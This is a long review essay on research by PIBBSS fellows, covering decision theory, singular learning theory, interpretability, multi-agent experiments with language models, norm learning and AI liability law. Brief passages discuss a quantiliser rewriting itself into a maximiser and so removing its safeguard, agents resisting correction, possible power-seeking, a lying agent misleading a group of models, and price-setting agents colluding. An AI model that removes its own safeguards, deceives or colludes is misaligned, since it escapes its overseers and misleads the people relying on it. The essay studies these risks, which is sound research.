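Soto has most emphasised the conflict between using information and being safe from exploitation. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, the swerver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both get 0. Suppose your opponent throws away the steering wheel and makes sure that you see it. If you use this information, you swerve and get 1 instead of 0. But an opponent who can predict that you will do this has an incentive to throw away the wheel. If you instead go straight whatever you see, nobody gains by threatening you, but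 you crash if you meet a driver with the same policy.

An updateless agent must decide in advance how much its action will depend on what it learns, using only its prior, the beliefs it starts with. Agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that work badly together. Soto explained this for a general audience in February 2024, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, and followed it two days later with a post on partial updatelessness. He argued that nobody has shown that superintelligent agents would find it easy to cooperate just because they are updateless. More intelligence makes agents better at arranging cooperation but also at taking a larger share.

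Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, objected that a properly updateless agent never has to avoid learning anything. Soto agreed and said he had caricatured such agents as "scared" of information to make the post easier to follow. He thought the trade-off remains when agents learn everything and must decide which actions should depend on what they have learned.

Another commenter, who admired the 2023 report, proposed a compromise in which an agent ignores observations when deciding but always uses the results of calculations. This agent would refuse to pay in the pi game and lose a little in such games, but it would never have a reason to think less clearly. Soto doubted that anyone can draw a sharp line between calculations and observations. He also worried that other agents would not accept the compromise. The commenter replied that few realistic situations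 seem to reward logical updatelessness. I think this is the right point to pursue. Soto's best candidates for such situations were cases of bargaining.

Updatelessness can also get in the way of learning. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, which means giving a little probability to many strange worlds. Suppose one of them contains powerful lizards who reward agents on Earth for refusing to pay in games like counterfactual mugging. An ordinary agent would disregard the lizards after noticing that there are none, but an updateless agent keeps weighing the rewards they would have given. If those rewards are large enough, it refuses to pay.

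Demski has continued to work on tiling. The discussion around *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes an admission that UDT choosing to keep itself was only a conjecture, and an argument that this conjecture is probably false. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. Earlier researchers had studied agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, but were hindered by Löb's theorem, which limits how far a logical system can trust its own proofs. Agents that reason with probabilities can avoid this obstacle. While planning a further theorem, Demski wrote the essay *Coherent Care*, which defends the appeal of UDT without claiming that it is the perfect decision theory.

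### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Cecilia Wood approached a similar question from economics in 2023. She studied a formal model of an agent that can change its own utility function or its way of making decisions, and found that the model is more general than von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework. She then used it to ask whether an agent would keep a gentler way of optimising if it could replace it.

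A quantiliser is roughly the kind of agent she had in mind. Suppose it ranks 1,000 plans that a person might plausibly try and picks one at random from the best 100. It is unlikely to choose the highest-scoring plan, which may exploit a loophole. But if one of those 100 plans is "turn myself into a maximiser", the quantiliser has a 1% chance of choosing it each time. Over 100 such decisions, the chance that it does so at least once, and so removes its own safeguard, is about 63%.

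Ammann and Nešić quote a mentor who learned two theorems from a fellow that summer. One is that weak reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency, and the other gives necessary and sufficient conditions for strong reflective stability. The quotation is anonymous, but the theorems are probably Wood's, since her project is the closest match in subject.

The mentor did not define the terms, which are used in more than one way. Dynamic consistency usually means that an agent carries out its plans. For example, someone is dynamically inconsistent if they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 take the $100 rather than wait another day. An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its decision rule when given the chance to change it. On a natural reading, stability is weak if keeping the current rule is among the options the agent considers best, and strong if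 the agent considers every change worse.

These definitions show roughly why the first theorem should hold. An agent that expects its later self to abandon the plan isn't stable, because by its present preferences it would do better to install a rule that follows the plan. If an agent's later self will always do what its present self wants, no new rule can improve on the old one, so keeping the old one is among the best options. Another rule might do equally well, however, so the argument gives only weak stability. This matters for safety because an agent whose willingness to accept correction is only weakly stable has no reason either to remove that willingness or to preserve it.

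Counterfactual mugging shows that the equivalence depends on what consistency means. Philosophers call an agent sophisticated if it predicts its own later choices and makes only plans that it will carry out. Such an agent foresees that it would refuse to pay, plans to refuse, and does refuse, so it is dynamically consistent in the usual sense. But before the toss it would turn itself into an agent that pays, since that is worth $4,950 on average, so it is not reflectively stable. The theorem holds only if consistency means that the later self does what the earlier self would most have wanted, or if the setting excludes predictors who reward agents for what they would have done in other circumstances.

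Also in 2023, George Deane and Giles Howdle asked how a system might come to regard itself as an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, as people do with chess programs. Deane and Howdle described "auto-intentional" systems, which take this stance towards themselves. They explored whether a system could learn to plan effectively by doing so, and whether it would then tend to seek power. In a second project, on self-deception, Deane asked whether AI systems could develop something like the motivated inattention that contributes to delusions in people.

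### Causes at different levels of description

Brady Pelkey's 2023 project examined explanations that treat an AI's goal as a cause of its actions. Researchers on causal incentives graph which variables affect which others to work out what an agent has reason to influence. Pelkey connected this work with causal models of systems that change continuously over time, and compared both with richer but less formal philosophical accounts of intentional action.

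As a fellow in 2024, Magdalena Wache helped to formalise factored space models, an alternative to causal graphs that extends earlier work by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. When one variable is completely determined by others, there is often no causal graph that represents all the independences between the variables and no others. The temperature of a gas, for instance, is determined by the motion of its molecules, and a network's goal, if it has one, is determined by its parameters. Factored space models can describe variables at several levels at once.

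The basic definitions are short:

- A factored space is a set of possible worlds in which each world is a combination of independent choices, one from each of several factors. With two coins, the factors are the first toss and the second toss, and there are four worlds.
- A variable is anything whose value depends only on which world is the actual one.
- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that is enough to determine its value.
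- Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common.

Let A be the result of the first toss and B the result of the second, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The variable "A xor B" is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. The history of A contains only the first toss, and the history of B only the second, so A and B are structurally independent. The history of A xor B contains both tosses, because neither toss alone determines whether the results differ. The history of A also contains the first toss, so A and A xor B are not structurally independent.

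Yet with fair coins they are statistically independent. The table gives the probability of each world for two fair coins and for two bent coins that each land heads 80% of the time.

| A | B | A xor B | Fair coins | Bent coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

With fair coins, the chance that the results differ is one half whether the first coin lands heads or tails, so knowing A doesn't help you predict A xor B. With the bent coins, the chance is 0.16 ÷ 0.80 = 20% if the first coin lands heads and 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 80% if it lands tails. A and A xor B were independent only because the second coin was exactly fair, but A and B remain independent however the coins are bent.

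The main theorem shows that, in general, two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that treats the factors as independent. Researchers can use this to distinguish independence due to how a system works from independence due to particular probabilities. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, which requires a more complicated definition of history, and it generalises the corresponding result for causal graphs.

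The example also shows why the choice of factors matters. The same four worlds can be described by A and A xor B, which makes B the derived variable, since it is 1 exactly when the other two differ. Data from fair coins fit both descriptions equally well, but data from the bent coins fit only the description using A and B, because A and A xor B are no longer independent. Researchers studying a neural network have to find the factors themselves, which may be harder than any later step.

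Garrabrant, Wache and several colleagues published the theory as a paper at the end of 2024. PIBBSS praised Wache for making difficult ideas more accessible without losing rigour, and for bringing the work close to publication in a short time. Others had begun the theory before she joined and continued to develop it with her, which may partly explain why the work got further in three months than the 2022 team's attempt to start a theory of its own.

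## What did fellows from mathematics, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine find out about neural networks?

Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, and Yevgeny Liokumovich, a 2024 fellow, both worked on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models, such as neural networks, where different parameter settings can give the same behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies a signal by 2 in one layer and by 3 in the next gives the same output as one that multiplies it by 6 and then by 1.

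Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learners, which update a prior over parameter settings on the data to get a posterior. AI companies train networks by gradient descent instead, so researchers who want to apply the theory to AI need to know how much of it carries over.

### The free energy formula

Bayesians can compare models by their free energy. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed data, averaged over its parameter settings, and lower is better. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives Watanabe's main result as follows:

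Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ

- n is the number of data points.
- Lₙ(w₀) is the average loss, or error, at w₀, one of the best parameter settings. The first term therefore measures how well the model can fit the data.
- λ is the learning coefficient. It says how quickly the set of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the standard for "nearly" gets stricter. A small λ means that many settings are almost as good as the best.
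- m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. It is 1 in ordinary cases.
- Rₙ is a remainder that stays bounded on average as n grows.

A regular model has one best parameter setting, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it. λ is then half the number of parameters, and m is 1. In singular models, λ can be smaller.

For example, suppose two models each have two parameters and fit the data equally well. One is regular, with loss w₁² + w₂². The other predicts y by multiplying x by w₁ and then by w₂, although y is unrelated to x. Its loss is w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The table compares them at n = 10,000, leaving out the remainder.

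| | w₁² + w₂² | w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings | one point | both axes |
| λ | 1 | 1/2 |
| m | 1 | 2 |
| λ log n | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| (m − 1) log log n | 0 | 2.2 |
| Total penalty | 9.2 | 2.4 |

The difference of 6.8 means that the singular model gives the data a probability about 900 times higher than the regular model does, although both have the same number of parameters. This is because far more of the singular model's parameter settings have a low loss. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of its settings have a loss below 0.0001, compared with less than 0.01% of the regular model's.

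The same reasoning applies within a single model. Among settings with equal loss, the posterior concentrates around the most degenerate ones, which have the most nearby settings that are almost as good. Some interpretability researchers estimate λ during training to detect when a network's internal structure changes. In a two-layer transformer (a small version of the design behind language models), plateaus in λ marked the boundaries between stages of learning.

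### Where training gets stuck

The post *My impression of singular learning theory* accepted the mathematics but doubted that it would apply to real networks, because its author saw no mechanism that would draw stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to singular points. SGD estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step, so each step is noisy. Unlike a Bayesian learner, which considers all settings at once, SGD must move from one setting to another.

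Corlouer tested this on models small enough to plot and published the results as *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024). Each model multiplied its input by Q, a polynomial in one or two parameters. The inputs and outputs were unrelated random numbers, so the best value of Q was always 0 and the loss was Q². He ran SGD many times from random starting points, typically with batches of 20 data points and a learning rate (step size) of 0.01.

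In the table, c is a fixed number, and λ follows the usual definition. (The post's own formula makes λ twice as large, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

| Loss | λ | Where the posterior concentrates | Where SGD went |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + c)²(w − c)⁴ | 1/2 at −c, 1/4 at c | c | almost always to c |
| (w + c)⁴(w − c)⁶ | 1/4 at −c, 1/6 at c | c | to the minimum on the side where it started |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at the origin | the origin | slowly towards the origin |
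| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line and at the origin, where m is 2 | the origin, but slowly | to the line, where it stayed |

On the first loss, almost all of 10,000 runs had crossed to the flatter minimum after 500 steps when the learning rate was above about 0.007 and c was above about 1.6. A larger c raised the barrier between the two minima, but it also made the sharp minimum steeper. This increased the noise there enough to make escape easier despite the higher barrier. On the second loss, both minima were flat and Corlouer never saw a run escape.

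The two-parameter models show why. On the third loss, the average gradient is zero everywhere on the line w₁ = 0, but individual batches still push SGD sideways off the line, where the loss slopes down towards the origin. The runs therefore zigzagged along the line towards the origin, slowing down as they got closer, and had not reached it after 5,000 steps.

On the fourth loss, these sideways pushes disappear. The gradient from any batch is the gradient of Q multiplied by a number that depends on the data. On the line, the gradient of Q is zero, so no batch can move SGD. More generally, Corlouer showed that for models like his, the noise near a critical point (where the average gradient is zero) is proportional to the curvature of the loss. SGD can therefore leave the point along curved directions but tends to get stuck along flat ones.

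Neither failure clearly contradicts the theory. The second loss has a barrier, which affects SGD but not a Bayesian learner. The fourth has no barrier, but the theory gives the origin only a slight advantage there, through m. Still, the runs on the fourth loss did not drift towards the origin even slowly, so SGD and Bayesian learning differ. It is unclear how much this matters for large networks, because developers usually stop training language models before they settle at a minimum, and large networks have far more directions in which to escape.

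Work on larger networks had already suggested a partial answer to the sceptic. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) found that SGD noise tends to pull networks towards simpler subnetworks, in which some neurons vanish or duplicate others. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, ICLR 2026) modelled long training runs as diffusion through a porous material. It found that if SGD settles into a steady distribution in some region, that distribution is in effect a tempered Bayesian posterior (one with sharper or flatter peaks), adjusted for how accessible different settings are. This adjustment is consistent with Corlouer's results, since his stuck runs could not reach good settings nearby.

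IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes another recent result in a research summary. In a model that researchers can solve exactly, SGD moves toward places where the gradient fluctuates least, which are not necessarily flat. Corlouer's runs also stopped where the gradient no longer fluctuated. But *Math for AI safety* still lists the relation between the theory and gradient descent as a central open question.

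### The constant terms

Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, derived higher-order and constant terms of the free energy, which most users of the theory leave in the remainder Rₙ and ignore. These terms matter because log n grows slowly. In the example above, the penalties differ by only 6.8 at 10,000 data points, so a constant of a few units could offset much of the difference. If two regions of parameter space have the same loss, λ and m, their ranking depends entirely on these smaller terms.

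He also extended the Jeffreys prior to singular models. The Jeffreys prior is a standard prior that doesn't depend on how one writes down the parameters. It weights each parameter setting by how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in all the parameters, using the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. In the w₁w₂ model, some small change always leaves the predictions the same, so the determinant is zero everywhere and the usual formula gives no prior.

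Watanabe's results describe what happens as the number of data points, n, goes to infinity. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) addresses limited data in another way, by developing a version of the theory for finite n.

### Heavy-tailed noise

In 2024, Wesley Erickson studied the noise in SGD. Theorists often assume that this noise is Gaussian, which implies that very large steps almost never happen. With heavy-tailed noise, the probability of a step larger than t falls only as a power of t. If that power is 1.5, steps larger than 10t are only about 32 times rarer than steps larger than t, and the variance is infinite.

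Erickson investigated how such noise affects the way networks learn. With Gaussian noise, SGD usually needs several steps in the same direction to cross the barrier around a minimum, but with heavy-tailed noise a single large step can be enough. *Adaptive Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that heavy-tailed noise is more likely than Gaussian noise to get SGD out of a sharp minimum. Heavy-tailed noise might have freed some of the runs that got stuck on Corlouer's second loss. But unusual data would not have helped on the fourth, because multiplying a zero gradient by any number still gives zero.

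Escaping more easily can also hurt, because a large step can take the network out of a good region. A 2024 talk at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, noted evidence that heavier tails are not consistently linked to better or worse performance on new data. Engineers commonly limit large steps by clipping the gradient, which means scaling it down whenever it exceeds a threshold. According to *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD* (2025), this works well in practice, but the existing theory assumed large, growing thresholds, while practitioners use small, constant ones. The abstract of a talk in the programme of ELLIIT's *Focus Period Lund 2026* still describes SGD's behaviour under heavy-tailed noise as poorly understood in theory.

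### Geometry from neuroscience

Neuroscientists once studied the brain mostly one neuron at a time. As they learned to record from more neurons, many began to study whole populations instead. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* recommends that interpretability researchers do the same. The activity of 1,000 neurons at one moment is a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Pictures of dogs produce a cloud of such points, which neuroscientists call a manifold, and pictures of cats produce another. The two clouds are tangled together early in visual processing, but later a flat boundary can separate them. *Neural population geometry* (2021) reviews methods for measuring this untangling and similar changes of shape in brains and artificial networks.

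Nischal Mainali applied these methods to large language models as a fellow in 2023. Jan Bauer, a doctoral student in theoretical neuroscience with a physics degree, became a fellow in 2024. His project was on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. He was particularly interested in chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. His *CV* lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner as his mentor.

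In the final survey of 2023, one fellow, whom Ammann and Nešić quote without naming, wrote that "methods from computational neuroscience don't import one-to-one" and that some might not produce anything useful for interpretability. The fellow still considered population geometry a good candidate to use alongside other methods, and thought there might be a route to a general theory of biological and artificial networks. One likely reason the methods don't transfer directly is that neuroscientists developed many of them to cope with noisy recordings from a small sample of neurons, a problem interpretability researchers don't have.

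Later work suggests that at least one of these methods is useful for studying reasoning. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 256 logic problems, each a nested expression of ANDs, ORs and XORs with 31 steps. The model got 99.2% of the final answers right when it wrote out its reasoning and 59% when it had to answer immediately.

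For each step, the researchers sorted the model's activations by whether the correct result was true or false. They then calculated N*, the number of random dimensions needed to separate the two groups with a flat boundary, and defined the manifold capacity as 2/N*. For example, the capacity is 0.1 if the groups are tangled and N* is 20, and 0.4 if they are well separated and N* is 5.

The capacity for a step rose sharply just before the model wrote down the result, then fell back. It rose again, but less, when the model needed that result for a later step. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the result from the activations, remained accurate long after the capacity had fallen, so someone using only a probe would probably have missed this rise and fall. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model still had the information but keeps only the results it currently needs well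 separated. They saw the same pattern in two other models, and in a task where the model had to decide from a written description whether an applicant met a set of criteria.

Other researchers are also studying Bauer's question about in-context learning. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, study it in terms of untangling. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), from Google DeepMind, found that models use different computational strategies for differently structured tasks, and that this affects the geometric measurements. One geometric change therefore seems unlikely to account for all in-context learning.

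### Sparse autoencoders and co-occurrence

Matthew Clarke came to PIBBSS in 2024 from cancer research. He had used computer models of biological networks to look for better combinations of breast cancer drugs, and later to predict how tumours become resistant to treatment. In London he studied sparse autoencoders, then among the most popular interpretability tools, with his mentor, Joseph Bloom, and with Hardik Bhatnagar.

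A language model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to sort them out:

1. It takes the model's activations for one token (a word or part of a word) and converts them into a longer list of numbers, called latents.
2. It reconstructs the original activations from that list.
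3. Its training penalises errors in the reconstruction, and also penalises active latents, so that only a few are active at once.

Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent and give it a label, such as "Friday". This works best if each latent's meaning doesn't depend on which other latents are active.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested a simple version of this idea. If two latents are independent, the fraction of tokens on which both are active should equal the product of the fractions on which each is active. Two latents that are each active on 1% of tokens should both be active on 0.01%, or about 205 of the 2,048,000 tokens sampled.

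They used seven autoencoders, with between 768 and 49,152 latents each, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They also studied the newer and larger Gemma-2-2b. In GPT-2 Small, the average number of active latents per token rose with autoencoder size and levelled off at around 30. The rates at which pairs of latents occurred together were much more spread out than they would be if the latents were independent. Many pairs were active together less often than chance would predict, and a minority more often.

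To find groups of related latents, the researchers scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both latents were active by the number on which at least one was. For example, if one latent is active on 100 tokens, another on 80, and both on 60, the score is 60/120 = 0.5. They linked pairs that scored above a threshold, and raised the threshold until no group had more than 200 members. Most latents ended up with no links to any other.

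The groups that remained were often easy to interpret. One in Gemma-2-2b had latents for "some of" and "all of". Both were active on "most of", and their relative strength changed gradually from "many of" to "almost all of". In another group, several latents for different uses of "how" were active together when the meaning was ambiguous. The researchers suggest that this could help measure how uncertain a model is about what someone meant.

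One group of latents in GPT-2 Small had a latent for each day of the week and an eighth that was active alongside any of them when the day's name had no space before it. Examined alone, the eighth looked like a second latent for Tuesday, so a researcher could have labelled it "Tuesday" by mistake.

Clarke and colleagues found that most latents still made sense individually, and that the number and size of the groups fell as the autoencoders got larger. Some groups may therefore exist only because a small autoencoder has too few latents. It might have to combine "red" and "circle" where a larger one could have a latent for "red circle". Co-occurrence is also harder to detect in larger autoencoders. With 30 of 49,152 latents active per token, an average pair would coincide by chance less than once in the whole sample, so researchers would need much more text to measure whether most pairs are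 independent.

Other researchers soon found limits to what larger autoencoders could solve. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), including Bloom, trained a second autoencoder on the latents of the first and found that many could be divided further. A latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that latents active on a large share of tokens, which Clarke's team had also noticed, often correspond to something real in the model. Many researchers had suspected that these latents were a flaw in the training.

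In 2026 interpretability researchers are paying more attention to the shapes that latents form together, which brings their work closer to Mainali's and Bauer's. The interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* that sparse autoencoders miss larger structures because they break a representation into many separate directions. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) gives the example that models represent the days of the week as a circle. Clarke's team had found the same circle in their group of weekday latents, confirming an earlier result by other researchers. Each of the seven latents made sense as a day, but the team could see the order of the week only when they plotted the latents together.

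## What came of the projects from biology, social science, philosophy and law?

Clarke, Bauer and Mainali studied what goes on inside a single model. Fellows from biology and the social sciences were more often interested in what several agents do together. Language models suit this research because an experiment on a small society of them can cost just a few dollars. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, studied the companies that build the models.

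### Army ants and groups of language models

Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow, worked in architecture before doing a PhD on army ants at Princeton. These ants hold on to one another to form bridges that shorten the colony's route and scaffolds that catch falling ants and prey. Each ant responds only to what it senses nearby, and none directs the building.

*Ant Inspiration in AI Safety* (Carruthers, 2024) explains how Lutz got from ants to AI. Worker ants don't reproduce and are related to one another, so natural selection acts on the colony, and the intelligence is in the colony rather than in any one ant. Lutz thinks something similar could happen in a system of many AI agents if people optimise the whole system's performance, perhaps without meaning to. The system could then become very capable, and destructive, even if each agent were fairly dumb. The parallel is weaker for a group of models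 that are merely connected to one another, since nothing has selected the group for its results.

For his project, Lutz investigated which capabilities, if any, might emerge in a group of language models but not in a single, more powerful model. This test is stricter than comparing the group with one of its own members, because the group could beat that member just by having more attempts. He ran a range of experiments that summer but doesn't appear to have published them.

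He then took a research post shared by the University of York and Advai, a British company that tests AI systems. One of his early experiments there resembled the game of broken telephone. In a group of 8 to 16 agents, one started with the true answer and the others with random guesses. They talked in pairs and changed partners each round. If every agent that received the true answer had accepted it and passed it on, the number that had it could have doubled each round, reaching all the agents in a group of 16 after four rounds. Instead, several false answers quickly spread. Carruthers gives no error rates, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

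A later paper, *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), measured how a lying agent affects groups of models that have to piece together what happened in a story. A majority reached the truth in 72.5% of 360 runs without a liar, but in only 14.17% of 360 runs when one agent lied, even though the researchers left that agent's vote out of both counts. Some members adopted the false account and others became unsure. Of the three models tested, Grok-4.5 did best without a liar and worst with one, so accuracy in an honest group is a poor guide to how well a model resists deception.

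The spread of information also depends on the shape of the network. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) let agents choose their own connections, then fixed the network and followed claims through it for five rounds. True information spread well when the best-connected agents were reliable, and false information spread when they were not. This partly answers Lutz's question at Advai about what people can control to make groups of agents more robust. For example, they could check the best-connected agents first.

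Results like these also depend on the instructions the agents are given. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines a telephone game in which 15 agents had passed on a message with little distortion. Their prompt had told them to pass it on "as accurately as possible". The researchers repeated the game with that instruction, without it, and with the opposite instruction, and concluded that the prompt explained the earlier accuracy. Studies of how groups of models naturally behave therefore need prompts that don't ask for the behaviour being measured.

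Lutz's original question is still open. *LLM Collectives Self-Organize to Solve Problems Following Hallmarks of Biological Collective Intelligence* addresses it by comparing groups of LLMs to groups of cells. The post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* leaves open whether the ideas needed to understand large groups of models will come from swarm intelligence, economics, sociology or somewhere else.

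### Evolution in text

Sambita Modak, also a fellow in 2023, drew on evolutionary theory. Modak prompted early GPT-3 models repeatedly, sometimes giving them different roles, and tracked how traits of the text changed. Another set of experiments placed agents in a space with limited resources. Space can be a resource that agents compete for, the habitat where they meet, or just a way for researchers to map what happens. Modak also reviewed where evolution in AI systems resembles biological evolution and where it doesn't. No results from any of this work seem to have been published.

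*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) lists variation, transmission and selection as the requirements for evolution. Text that models pass on clearly has the first two, and models can provide the third by keeping some kinds of content and dropping others. The paper also mentions earlier experiments in which stories passed between models changed in bursts, as stories passed between people do, and in which models, like people, favoured social and negative information. Modak's approach was therefore reasonable, whatever its results.

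### Cooperation in the Donor Game

Aron Vallinder, a fellow in 2024, made selection explicit. He and Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind studied indirect reciprocity, in which people help someone because it makes others more likely to help them later. It depends on reputation, since the person who helps you may be a stranger. They used a version of the Donor Game:

1. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each. Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy.
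2. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form random pairs of a donor and a recipient. The donor gives up any amount it likes, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The two roles alternate from round to round.
3. The donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what that earlier recipient had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds back.
4. The six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own.
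5. The game starts again, for 10 generations in all.

An agent does best in any single round by keeping everything, but if everyone does so, they all finish with 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, the average rises to 15 in the first round and doubles in each of the other 11, reaching 30,720. Between these extremes, the final average depends heavily on how much donors give. By the same arithmetic, it would be about 14 units if every donor always gave 6%, 394 if they gave 50%, and 1,109 if they gave 62%.

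Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. They then repeated it with a punishment option, which let a donor spend some of its own units to take away twice as many from the recipient.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over the generations | rose | changed little | fell slightly |
| Change per generation in share donated, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
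| Opening donation in a sample strategy, generation 1 | 40% | "moderate" | 20% |
| The same, generation 10 | 62% | "moderate" | 6% |
| Encounters with punishment, when allowed | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |
| Effect of allowing punishment on scores | rose | fell a lot | changed little |

Results differed widely between runs as well as between models. Claude's agents failed to build up cooperation in two of the five runs, so the researchers' word "reliably" slightly overstates the result. The average donation in the first generation was 44% and 47% in those two runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a certain level of generosity at the start to avoid ending in mutual selfishness. The results are consistent with this, but five runs are too few to establish it.

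The result on punishment is harder to interpret because Claude's agents punished each other at a rate of only 0.06%, or at most about four times across all five runs. The possibility of punishment may have encouraged them to give more, or the runs with punishment may have had luckier starts.

Reputation clearly mattered, because when donors could see only one round back, cooperation among Claude's agents increased less and the small gains among Gemini's disappeared. This is probably because a refusal to give is ambiguous. If Bob gave nothing to Carol, he may be selfish, or he may have been punishing Carol for her selfishness, and an observer needs Carol's record to tell which.

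PIBBSS considered the project solid progress, and the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems accepted it as an extended abstract. All three models are now far out of date, so the ranking is of little use for judging today's AI. The method is still useful, because developers can run it on each new model for a few dollars. They would need to add groups that mix different models, since real agents will deal with agents built on other models. They would also need to decide when a low score is desirable because, as Vallinder and Hughes point out, cooperation between agents that set prices for rival firms is collusion.

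### Working out a community's rules

Ninell Oldenburg's 2023 project was about how newcomers learn a society's rules. Someone who moves to a new country picks up many rules by watching what people do and, especially, what they pass up. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built artificial agents that learn this way. The agents assume that everyone else follows one shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests, and they use Bayes' theorem to work out what those rules are.

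Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance of a rule against taking apples from other people's land. It reckons that an agent next to such an apple would take it 80% of the time if there were no rule, but only 5% of the time if there were one. It then sees an agent walk past the apple:

P(rule | walks past) = (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 35%

If three more agents walk past, the probability rises to 71%, then 92%, then 98%. If a fifth agent takes an apple, it falls to 78%. So one violation doesn't destroy the belief, and agents can still teach the rule even if nobody has ever punished them.

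In the real model, the newcomer calculates these likelihoods by planning. It works out how good each action would be for the other agent with and without the rule, and assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely. It considers 68 possible rules and updates its belief in each as if no other rule existed, because there are too many combinations of rules to consider.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world where agents eat apples that grow back more slowly as a river gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five rules, such as that cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted. Groups with these rules collected more apples and kept their fields alive. A newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, while methods that learn by trial and error from punishment need millions.

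The newcomer also learned rules that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it was confident about were real, or roughly four real rules and nine others. Some of the nine overlapped with real ones, because a rule about a river 40% dirty largely follows from one about a river 30% dirty. Others were mistakes. For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so nobody ever moved around when it was that bad, and the newcomer concluded that moving then was forbidden.

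The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a rule that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer gave the rule a probability of only about 40%. A person would probably have seen that the farmers were trying to pay.

The researchers then let agents die and replaced them with new ones that didn't know the rules. A prohibition survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Many obligations applied only to one role, so a young cleaner had just one older cleaner to watch. The agents also reconsidered which rules to follow every 10 steps, and tended to abandon long tasks halfway.

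When three agents started without any rules, they still converged on some, many of them useless, because each took the others' behaviour as evidence of rules. I think this is the most important result for alignment. An agent that learns norms by observation learns what a community does, including its accidents and bad habits, and the agent's compliance then becomes evidence for the next newcomer. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect better rules to emerge if agents are more strategic about which ones they follow, and suggest that language models could supply sensible starting beliefs.

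### Charging AI companies for near misses

Weil had worked mainly on climate law and policy before his fellowship in 2023. His project concerned tort law, which covers car accidents, medical malpractice and most other civil wrongs apart from breaches of contract. A defendant who loses a tort case normally pays compensatory damages, which are meant to leave the victim no worse off than before the injury. The prospect of paying also gives people a reason to be careful. An AI company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would weigh that harm like any other cost.

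Weil sees two reasons why this doesn't work for AI under current American law. Victims usually have to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and not building the system at all doesn't count as one. Weil would therefore have courts treat training and deploying powerful, poorly understood systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. Companies would then face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the harm even if they had been careful.

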